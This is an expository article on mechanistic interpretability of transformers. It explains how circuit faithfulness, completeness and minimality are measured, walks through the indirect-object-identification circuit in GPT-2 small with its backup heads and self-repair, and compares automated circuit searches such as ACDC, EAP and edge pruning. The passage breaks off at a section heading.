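# Faithfulness and brevity in circuit explanations of transformers

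## What a circuit explanation claims, and how fidelity and length are measured

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computation. Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. A circuit explanation is a claim that a small part of the network carries out one particular behaviour, usually with a short account of how.

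Much of the research has used a task about names. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", even small models continue with "Mary". The five-word description "it names the other person" is accurate for a model that does the task well, but it gives no mechanism. It would fit a model that searches for the name occurring once, and also one that rules out the name occurring twice. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between behavioural study, which treats the model as a black box and records inputs and outputs, and mechanistic study, which characterises how the model computes the output. A circuit explanation is a claim about that computation, so correct predictions alone cannot establish it.

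### The transformer as a graph

Circuit research still relies on the picture that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, laid out. Each token position carries a vector, the residual stream, which starts as a numerical encoding of the token. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. If h₀ is the starting vector, and one ignores a rescaling step, the stream after layer L is

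h_L = h₀ + (attention output + MLP output), summed over layers 1 to L.

Attention heads move information from one token position to another. Each head performs two separable computations. The first determines which positions the head reads from: it compares a "query" computed at the current position with a "key" computed at each available position, and the head attends most where they match. The second determines what the head copies from those positions and the form in which it writes that information. In the name task, a head at the end of the sentence might attend to "Mary" and write something that raises the score of "Mary". Heads in the same layer run independently, and their outputs add up. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. They project the stream onto a much larger set of neurons, apply a nonlinear function to each neuron, and write the result back.

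Since the stream is a sum, the input of any component breaks down into contributions from each earlier one, so one can draw the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry one component's output to another's input. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP layer. With the token input and the output scores added, *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts 158 nodes and roughly 32,000 edges. There are so many edges because every component can read from every earlier one, and because the count treats a head's query, key and value (the content it copies) as separate inputs. A single head in the last layer has 432 incoming edges. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model, and could use individual neurons as nodes.

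An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, models work within this limit by storing far more features (properties of the input, such as "past tense") than they have dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly. A single neuron then takes part in many unrelated features, each of which involves many neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons with many purposes can also arise without superposition.

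In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) produced the mixing under controlled conditions. They trained a small model on children's stories, allowing only eight neurons per MLP layer to fire at a time, and then trained a denser MLP to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse ones. This mixing lengthens the list of parts behind a behaviour, and each part on the list also contributes to other behaviours. Sparse dictionaries, which re-express a model's activations in cleaner units, are one attempted remedy.

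### Ablation and the logit difference

Researchers test whether a part of a model matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with another value, running the rest of the computation, and checking how the model's output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare ways to choose the replacement value in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the part's average output over a dataset, which they consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Resample ablation uses the part's output on another input, usually a "corrupted" prompt that differs from the original "clean" one in some chosen respect.

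How the two prompts differ determines what the experiment can find. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", activations from "The Louvre is in" reveal the parts that process the landmark, whereas activations from an Italian version of the sentence reveal the parts that register the language. The experiment can't detect parts that behave the same on both prompts. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about who leads which country won't reveal whatever establishes that the answer should be a country. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) even say that the corrupted input largely defines the task.

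*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of models trained with most of their weights at zero, reports that mean ablation gives much more complete circuits than patching between paired prompts. It also repeats two existing objections to mean ablation. An average may put the model into a state that no real input produces, with unpredictable effects on performance, and it removes variation that the model may need. There seems to be no neutral way to switch a part off. Redundancy is also a problem, because if either of two heads is enough for the task, ablating one of them changes nothing, and a researcher who tests parts one at a time will miss both.

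Researchers usually measure the output by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average difference of about 3.5 on the name task, which makes the right name about 33 times (e^3.5) as likely as the wrong one.

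Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference over probability, partly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer, since a probability already near zero has little room to fall. In one of their tests on GPT-2 small, the logit difference identified both known heads of this kind, while probability identified only one. However, the logit difference ignores every token except the two compared, so a circuit that ranked "the" above both names could still match the model's logit difference exactly.

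### The faithfulness score

To test a whole circuit, researchers run the model on the clean prompt, ablate everything outside the circuit, and see how much of the behaviour survives. The usual score is

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

All three terms are logit differences between the same two answers. "Clean" is measured on the intact model, "corrupted" on the model with every component ablated, and "circuit" on the model with every component outside the circuit ablated.

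Suppose the clean value is 4 and the corrupted value is −1, a gap of 5. A circuit that reaches 3 has recovered 4 of those 5 units, so it scores 0.8. A circuit at 4 scores 1, and one at −1 scores 0. A circuit that reaches 5 scores 6/5, or 1.2. This happens when the full model contains components that push the right answer down and the circuit leaves them out. Ablation then removes their effect, so the circuit does the task better than the full model.

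Whether a score of 1.2 is good depends on the aim. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers use the word "faithfulness" both when they look for parts that help performance and when they want every part with an effect, including harmful ones. A score of 1.2 is better than 0.8 for finding helpful parts, but both should count as misses of 0.2 when the aim is to learn what the model does, as it surely is in explaining a model. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), a study of refusal and sycophancy, leaves values above 100% unadjusted and counts a circuit as faithful at 85% or more, a threshold taken from earlier work. Barez and colleagues add that the score can become very large when the clean and corrupted values are close together.

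The version in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) averages over prompts before dividing, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. With the same invented figures, a circuit that reaches 7 on half of the prompts and 1 on the other half has an average of 4 and a perfect score of 1, although it is wrong by 3 on every prompt.

Papers also compute different quantities under the same name. Korznikov and colleagues divide the probability that the circuit gives the right token by the probability that the full model gives it, with no corrupted baseline. Khadka compares the two distributions over all possible next tokens using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's divergence from the full model to the divergence with every edge cut. A score of 0.95 therefore means different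 things in the two studies. None of the formulas establishes whether the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task (completeness) or whether all the circuit's parts are necessary (minimality).

### Model, parts list, story

A circuit explanation simplifies a model in two steps. The model's full set of weights and operations is exact, but nobody can read it. The first step reduces it to a circuit, which is a list of parts and connections. The second step replaces that list with a few sentences about what the parts do. Either step can lose fidelity, but the faithfulness score measures only the first.

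For example, Korznikov and colleagues gave their story-trained model the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", and it predicted "eat" with probability 0.98. They found 11 MLP neurons that preserve 95% of that probability when every other MLP neuron is set to zero. Some respond to particular words in the prompt, some to hunger or to a named character, and some promote "eat" directly. The researchers then summarized the circuit in one sentence: when a hungry named character goes looking for something to do, predict a verb of eating.

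The list leaves out some parts of the model that support the answer, since the model still gives "eat" a fifth of its original probability when the 11 neurons are switched off instead. It also covers only MLP neurons, although the attention heads stay on throughout. The sentence further omits how strongly each neuron acts and how the groups combine. The 95% figure applies only to the list, because the sentence was never scored. One claim in the sentence was tested by forcing the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, which made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" more likely. That is decent evidence for the role of one neuron, but it doesn't test the rest of the sentence.

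A stricter test replaces a circuit's activations with others that the explanation treats as equivalent. If a neuron is supposed to exceed a threshold exactly when the current token is a variable containing a string, then any other realistic value above that threshold should work just as well. Causal scrubbing makes such substitutions throughout a circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* acknowledges that its circuits are not fully faithful by this standard, even though they come from models designed to be easy to interpret.

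Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, separate finding a circuit ("where") from interpreting it ("what"), and show that neither step need have a unique answer. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). They checked every possible circuit and found 85 with perfect accuracy. A single circuit could also have several valid interpretations, so perfect accuracy does not determine how a circuit should be interpreted.

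### Three kinds of length

"Short", like "faithful", can mean several things. The most common measure is the number of parts, which depends on what counts as a part. In Khadka's graph, for example, an entire MLP layer is a single node. A second measure is description length, the number of bits needed to state the explanation in an agreed code. A third is how many words a person can hold in mind and use.

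The hunger circuit's length differs on each measure. Identifying its 11 neurons among the model's 40,960 MLP neurons takes about 143 bits, but that excludes the 512 weights per neuron that determine what it responds to and what it writes. The story takes about twenty words. A circuit can also be a small share of the model and still be too long for a reader to keep in mind. When Khadka ran ACDC, an automated pruning method, on the name task, it needed 211 edges to reach a score of 0.90, which is under 1% of the graph. To test how well an explanation works for people, Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much better people who have it predict the model's behaviour on new inputs than people who don't.

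A short account may be inaccurate because the model produces the behaviour through thousands of small contributions, some of which any summary must leave out. The chosen parts may also be the problem, since the same computation might have a short description in better units than heads and many-purpose neurons. Or the method may be at fault, because the search missed a smaller circuit or the ablation did damage that lowered the circuit's score. Korznikov and colleagues repeated their search on 15 further prompts, and in 14 of them at most 50 neurons were enough to reach 0.95, with a median of 12. Short and fairly faithful lists of parts therefore exist for at least one language model, a five-layer model designed to be readable. The rest of the evidence bears on how far this holds for models not designed that way, and on whether the explanation stays faithful when the list is turned into a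 sentence.

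## A circuit worked out by hand: indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out by hand how GPT-2 small does the name task. To their knowledge, this was the largest attempt so far to explain a natural behaviour in a language model end to end. Researchers still test new methods on this circuit. The paper also introduced completeness and minimality as criteria for circuits, but its own circuit only partly meets them.

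The researchers call the task indirect object identification because the right answer names the person who receives something. In the example about Mary and John, the indirect object is "Mary", while "John" is the subject of the second clause and appears twice. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, with random names, places and objects, and the two names in either order. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, so much of the rest went to tokens that the logit difference ignores.

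### Seven classes of heads and a three-step story

Wang and colleagues switched a head off by mean ablation, replacing its output with its average over prompts that had the same sentence structure but three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". Averaging over the task's own prompts would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, which the task depends on.

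The researchers started at the output and worked backwards with a technique they named path patching, which measures how one head affects another through their direct connection. They stored the model's activations on a task prompt and on a three-name prompt. Then they gave the sending head its value from the three-name prompt, held every other head at its value from the task prompt, and recorded how the receiving head's input changed. Finally, they ran the task prompt again, changing only that input. If the logit difference dropped sharply, the receiving head depended on what the sending head wrote.

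Three late heads directly raise the score of the right answer. On average they gave 59% of their attention to the indirect object. To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads name movers. Using path patching, they traced what directs the name movers' attention to "Mary" and away from "John", first to four earlier heads and then to the heads that register the repetition. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

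| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the repetition by another route, through the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the prompt, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
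| Name mover | 3 | Copy the name they attend to, usually "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are ablated |

In the short account, duplicate token heads find the repeated name, S-inhibition heads suppress it, and name movers copy the other name.

In the three-step story, the model suppresses a name, but the S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, the identity of the repeated name and its position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in S-inhibition outputs from prompts that reversed one signal and kept the other. Reversing the position signal lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John" even though the identity signal was still correct. Reversing the identity signal lowered it only to 1.77.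 The model mostly marks a position to avoid, a detail missing from the three-step story.

The circuit also depends on parts of the model that it does not include. The researchers left every MLP layer running. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all of those layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The researchers also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

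Even so, the explanation can be used to make a prediction. If the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" after the prompt introduces both names and before John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" in these prompts, a behavior their analysis does not cover.

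### An 87% circuit and a shorter one that scores higher

Let F(X) be the average logit difference when the heads in X run normally and every other head is ablated, with M the full model and C the circuit. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness as the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, so a smaller value is better. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, so they credit the circuit with 87% of the model's performance. Researchers have since re-scored the circuit under other ablations and with causal scrubbing.

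The paper's appendix table of minimality tests lists a logit difference of 2.62 for the intact circuit, but a gap of 0.46 implies 3.10. With 2.62, the circuit would recover about 74%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so 87% is best read as approximate.

For comparison, the researchers scored a naive circuit of only the 13 most obvious heads, half as many as in the full circuit: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and two each of the induction, duplicate token and previous token heads. The gap between its score and the model's was only 0.1, so it achieved about 97% of the model's performance.

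The shorter circuit is therefore better by faithfulness alone. But the appendix table suggests that part of its advantage comes from omissions that offset each other. Removing the two negative name movers from the full circuit raised its logit difference from 2.62 to 4.07, well above the model's 3.56. The naive circuit leaves out those two heads and eleven others, most of which help. Omitting the negative name movers raises the logit difference and omitting the other eleven heads lowers it, so the total ends close to the model's even though the parts don't match.

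### Completeness and minimality

Redundancy also lets a faithful circuit leave out parts that the model uses. Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and its logit difference is 3 with either head alone and 0 with neither. The table shows the effect of removing heads from the model, from a circuit containing only A, and from a circuit containing both.

| Heads removed | Full model | Circuit with A only | Circuit with A and B |
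|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 3 | not in the circuit | 3 |
| A and B | 0 | not in the circuit | 0 |

Head A alone is a perfectly faithful circuit. But removing A from both the circuit and the model drops the circuit to 0 and leaves the model at 3. Someone who trusted the one-head explanation would wrongly predict that the model fails without A.

Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion catches this mistake. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score

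|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where C∖K means the circuit without K, and M∖K the model without K. The one-head circuit has an incompleteness of 3 when K contains A. The two-head circuit matches the model in every row, so it is complete.

It would be easy to conclude that the two-head circuit contains a superfluous head, because removing A alone changes nothing, and neither does removing B alone. The minimality criterion therefore allows other heads to be removed first. For every head v in the circuit there should be some set K, not containing v, for which

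|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. To test A, let K contain B. The circuit without B scores 3, and removing A as well brings it to 0, so A has a minimality score of 3. The same argument works for B, which means that the two-head circuit is minimal as well as complete.

Redundancy lengthens explanations because a complete circuit needs every head that could do a step, while a faithful circuit needs only one working head per step. If a behaviour takes three steps and the model has four interchangeable heads for each, a faithful circuit needs three heads and a complete one needs twelve. The short description of the behaviour need not grow as much, since "any of these four heads copies the name" covers all four, provided they really are interchangeable.

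Checking completeness in full is impractical because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and each requires its own ablation experiment. Finding the smallest adequate circuit is also computationally hard in general. Wang and colleagues tested random subsets, then whole classes of heads, and finally subsets built one head at a time by a greedy search to maximize the incompleteness score. Random subsets and whole classes gave small incompleteness scores for the 26-head circuit. The naive circuit did clearly worse on the same tests because the model kept working after removals that badly impaired the circuit.

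The greedy search found much larger gaps, up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). So for at least one set of removed heads, the circuit gives almost no indication of how well the model will do. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes. One combined two name movers with two induction heads and a previous token head. The researchers could not identify what the circuit was missing in these cases. The naive circuit had similarly large gaps under greedy search, so the 13 additional heads improved the result for removals a person would think to try, but not for the worst ones.

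Minimality was easier to satisfy. Every head had a minimality score of at least 1% of the model's logit difference for some choice of K. A duplicate token head had the highest score. Removing it after the other two heads in its class lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. Two of the backup heads barely passed, each lowering the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41 when removed.

This is a lenient test, because one favourable K is enough and 1% is a low threshold. It also ignores the direction of the change. One of the three name movers passed because removing it, after the other two, raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, although removing a name mover would be expected to lower it.

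### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers after ablating all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching on the ablated model and found other heads now writing the answer. They kept the eight with the largest effects among those not already in another class, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary.

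The label "backup name mover" fits four of the eight heads well, since they behave much like the name movers, but it fits the other four only loosely. Two of those attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second.

The appendix table shows how much these backup heads can contribute. Removing the three name movers from the circuit lowered its logit difference from 2.62 to 2.11, a loss of 0.51. Then removing six of the backups lowered it to 0.81, a further loss of 1.30. Removing the name movers first therefore makes them look less important than their backups.

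*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the takeover in more detail. On its prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups roughly tripled their direct contribution to the answer, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together had 1.9 times the effect of the individual removals added up. Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their normal output, so that they could not respond, lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. This is good evidence that the backups' response preserves the behaviour.

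A method that examines only the intact model will struggle to find backup heads. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and effect when ablated alone as an irrelevant head. They instead measure each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking places a random backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

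They then tested completeness for only one removed set K, the three name movers. Incompleteness was 0.47 for a primary circuit without the backup branch and 0.30 for the documented circuit. Adding the top eight heads from their own ranking to the primary circuit lowered it to 0.24. Another selection method reached 0.18, but ablating the heads it selected matched the effect of ablating the documented backups much less closely. Apparently, the wrong heads can produce a low incompleteness score for one removed set.

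In many models, other components compensate when some are ablated, which researchers call self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and might teach it to work without them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated whole attention layers and found that other layers compensated even in models trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair.

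Part of the compensation comes from the negative name movers. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of the two and found that its main role throughout the training data is to lower the score of any token that earlier layers already predict and that appears in the text so far. If the name movers add 1 to the score of "Mary" and the negative head subtracts 0.7 in response, their net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the name movers also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task to this mechanism. Their account of the negative heads is more definite than that of Wang and colleagues, who speculated that the heads hedge against confident mistakes.

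Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied self-repair on ordinary text in several model families. They compared how much a head directly adds to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

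Some of this repair is a side effect of ablation. Before the model computes its output scores, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for very roughly 30% of the repair. This part of the repair is not a reason to add more heads to the circuit.

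Rushing and Nanda also found that the backup name movers move names in more general text without any ablation, so the label "backup" describes how these heads behave on one narrow set of prompts. They are only moderately worried about the effect of repair on circuit research in general. A researcher building a circuit needs to know whether a head matters, and a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair will seldom hide them. The risk is greater for borderline heads and for narrow tasks where the repair is nearly total, such as the name task.

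Whether an explanation should include the backup heads depends on what it is for. An explanation of how the model answers ordinary prompts can leave out most of what they do, because the name movers do most of the copying. But someone who plans to disable the behaviour by deleting the name movers needs to know about the backups, since otherwise the deletion will appear to fail for no reason.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

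*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general account of why searches miss redundant parts. It classifies the connections entering a component by how their inputs combine. In an AND gate, the component has an effect only if all its inputs are present, while in an OR gate any one is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately.

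They built all three in a toy model with two heads feeding one ReLU-based function (a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero). For the AND and OR gates each head outputs 1, and for the ADDER gate the heads output 1 and 1.5. If x is the sum of the active heads' outputs, the gates are

AND: ReLU(x − 1)  OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x)  ADDER: ReLU(x)

| Gate | Both heads on | One on | Both off | Noising finds both | Denoising finds both |
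|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | yes | yes |

The last two columns follow from the first three. Most circuit searches use noising, which puts corrupted activations into the clean run to see how the output changes. In the table, this means going from "both on" to "one on", which changes the output of the AND and ADDER gates but not of the OR gate. Denoising restores clean activations in the corrupted run, going from "both off" to "one on". This reveals the inputs of the OR and ADDER gates, but not those of the AND gate, whose output stays at 0.

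A search that removes connections one after another will find one input of an OR gate even with noising, because once it discards one input as unimportant, the other becomes essential. Which input it keeps depends on the search order. A faster method that uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect, with all the others left in place, finds neither input.

Chen and colleagues derive from this that the smallest fully faithful circuit needs every input of the AND and ADDER gates but only one input of each OR gate. For completeness they use a looser measure than Wang and colleagues. They remove the whole circuit from the model and check how badly the model then performs. By that measure, the smallest complete circuit needs every input of the OR and ADDER gates but only one input of each AND gate, because removing one input disables an AND gate. Wang and colleagues' definition also requires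 the circuit to be faithful, so it would require every input of all three gate types.

The practical proposal is to run both noising and denoising and combine the results. Chen and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small on the name task and two others, with three search methods and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. At equal size, removing a combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing one found by noising alone, which indicates that the combined circuit contained more of what the model uses. The results were also more repeatable, as measured by generating 30 circuits from different random seeds and counting the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the name task, combining reduced the average disagreement by about 22 connections with ACDC, 5 with the gradient method and 90 with a method that learns which connections to keep,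 or between 0.5% and 9% of the circuit's size.

Faithfulness hardly changed, except with the gradient method, where the combined circuits did clearly better. Chen and colleagues accept that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better, and they describe their contribution as mostly theoretical. But redundant inputs don't affect faithfulness, so a method that recovers them shouldn't be expected to raise it. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which is about locating mechanisms as models are trained further, uses the combined procedure.

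Chen and colleagues classified the connections in the name circuit as OR, AND or ADDER gates. OR gates nearly always combined inputs from heads of the same class. For example, several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head and can stand in for each other. AND gates tended to combine inputs from different classes, such as S-inhibition and induction heads feeding a name mover. The three name movers form an ADDER gate at the output. This fits the idea that the steps in the short explanation come from connections between classes, and that much of the circuit's extra length comes from duplicate heads within a class.

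But the sorting is less reliable here than in the toy model. Connections that only noising finds count as AND, those that only denoising finds count as OR, and those that both find count as ADDER. If the noising and denoising circuits differ in size, some ADDER connections are misclassified, so Chen and colleagues keep the two circuits the same size. The proportions also depend on the search method. ACDC produced nearly equal numbers of each type, while the other two methods found far fewer OR connections, so these proportions can't be treated as facts about GPT-2 small.

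Backup heads don't fit neatly into the scheme either. Denoising restores a head's output from the clean run, but a fully dormant backup writes nothing useful in that run, so denoising would miss it just as noising does. The backups in GPT-2 small are only partly dormant, so denoising can detect some of their contribution. Seeing all of it requires removing the name movers first, so that the backups become more active.

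### Objections to the definitions

Niels and Iván, two researchers on the MATS training programme, argue that Wang and colleagues' formulas do not always match what "complete" and "minimal" suggest. Their first objection is that completeness includes faithfulness, because the incompleteness score equals the faithfulness gap when K is the empty set. A poor completeness result may therefore provide no new information. It also does not show which heads to add, since the test only removes heads.

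Although "incomplete" usually means that something is missing, removing a node can make a circuit complete under the formula. In one of their examples, head A does a task perfectly. Two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel, so the full model also does the task perfectly. A circuit of A and the +1 node fails because nothing cancels the extra 1, so it is incomplete by the formula. Deleting the +1 node makes it complete.

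The same example shows a problem with the minimality test. The circuit with all three nodes passes because deleting either constant node by itself ruins the result. But deleting both together leaves the result intact, and A alone is also faithful, complete and minimal. So a circuit can pass all three tests and still be three times as large as necessary. Niels and Iván conclude that the test should consider groups of nodes, which would require many more experiments.

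Whether a circuit is minimal also depends on how the model is divided. If a researcher treats the two constant nodes as one, removing that node has no effect, so the three-part circuit is no longer minimal. Splitting the node again makes the circuit minimal, although the computation is the same. This matters when comparing circuit lengths, because Wang and colleagues counted whole heads, while most automated searches count connections.

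Niels and Iván also point out that the completeness criterion requires a circuit to include every backup head, which they consider a design decision with arguments on both sides. In the name task, eight of the circuit's 26 heads are backups, so nearly a third of the circuit consists of heads that make their main contribution only after someone disables other parts of the model.

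## How fidelity rises with circuit size in automated searches

Wang and colleagues scored two circuits for the name task, one with 13 heads and one with 26. An automated search can produce circuits of any size, so researchers can measure how much faithfulness each increase in size adds. Most searches work on edges, and GPT-2 small has 32,491, too many to try every combination. The methods differ mainly in how they decide which edges to keep.

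### How the searches choose edges

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching experiments that researchers had run by hand. Their method, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts at the model's output and works back towards the input. At each node, it replaces the value carried by each incoming edge in turn with that edge's value on a corrupted prompt, then measures the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. If removing an edge raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes it and tests the remaining edges without it. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

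One test of ACDC used the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. But ACDC never restores an edge it has deleted, and in one experiment the result depended on the order in which it tested the edges. Testing each edge also requires another run of the model, which makes the method very slow on large models.

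Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the individual tests with an estimate. Edge attribution patching (EAP) gives each edge the score

(corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the metric

The gradient measures how fast the metric, such as the logit difference, changes as the edge's activation moves away from its clean value. The product is an estimate that holds if the metric keeps changing at that rate all the way to the corrupted value. EAP scores every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass, then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

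This is a rough approximation. On a task about completing Python documentation, the scores explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects of patching. EAP still matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, but this is weak evidence because the hand-found circuits may be incomplete.

EAP misses an edge if the metric is flat at the clean value. Suppose an edge carries 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference rises one for one with the activation up to 1 and then stops rising. Corrupting the edge lowers the logit difference by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the edge's score is zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and clean prompts. Their method, EAP-IG, uses five blends. If the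 activation in the example rises in equal steps, it takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at 0.6 and zero at the rest, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated effect is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. More blends would bring the estimate closer to the true effect of 1.

Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, aiming for circuits that recover 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges, partly because many of the heads it selected had no incoming edge in the circuit. EAP-IG avoided this problem. On the name task, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits built from real patching effects soon passed 0.8.

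ACDC judges edges one after another, and EAP and EAP-IG score each edge as if the others stayed in place. Edge pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, chooses the edges together. Every edge has a mask z between 0 and 1 and passes on

z × clean activation + (1 − z) × corrupted activation

Gradient descent adjusts all the masks at once, while the model's weights stay fixed. It minimises the KL divergence between the circuit and the model, plus a penalty that pushes the circuit towards a target size. At the end, each mask is rounded to 0 or 1.

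Bhaskar and colleagues compared three of the methods on a version of the name task with 30 sentence templates. Each search used 200 prompts and kept about 3.4% of the edges.

| Method | Basis for keeping an edge | KL divergence from the model | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Measured rise in KL divergence when the edge goes | 0.92 | 18,783 |
| EAP | Estimated effect of the edge on the task metric | 3.47 | 21 |
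| Edge pruning | Joint optimisation of KL divergence and size | 0.25 | 2,756 |

Choosing between the two names at random gives a divergence of 0.69, so ACDC's circuit did worse than chance. Edge pruning could match the faithfulness of a larger ACDC circuit with 2.65 times fewer edges. The number of edges a behaviour is said to need is therefore only the smallest number a particular search found, and a better search may find fewer.

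Edge pruning also works on larger models. In CodeLlama-13B, a 2023 model with 3.87 million edges, Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit of 1,041 edges for evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and False". The circuit's accuracy was 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model, but the two gave the same answer on only 90% of the prompts. If every answer was "True" or "False", the circuit must have been right and the model wrong on about 3.6% of all prompts. The two accuracies are close partly because these prompts offset some of those where only the model was right.

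### From a curve to an area score

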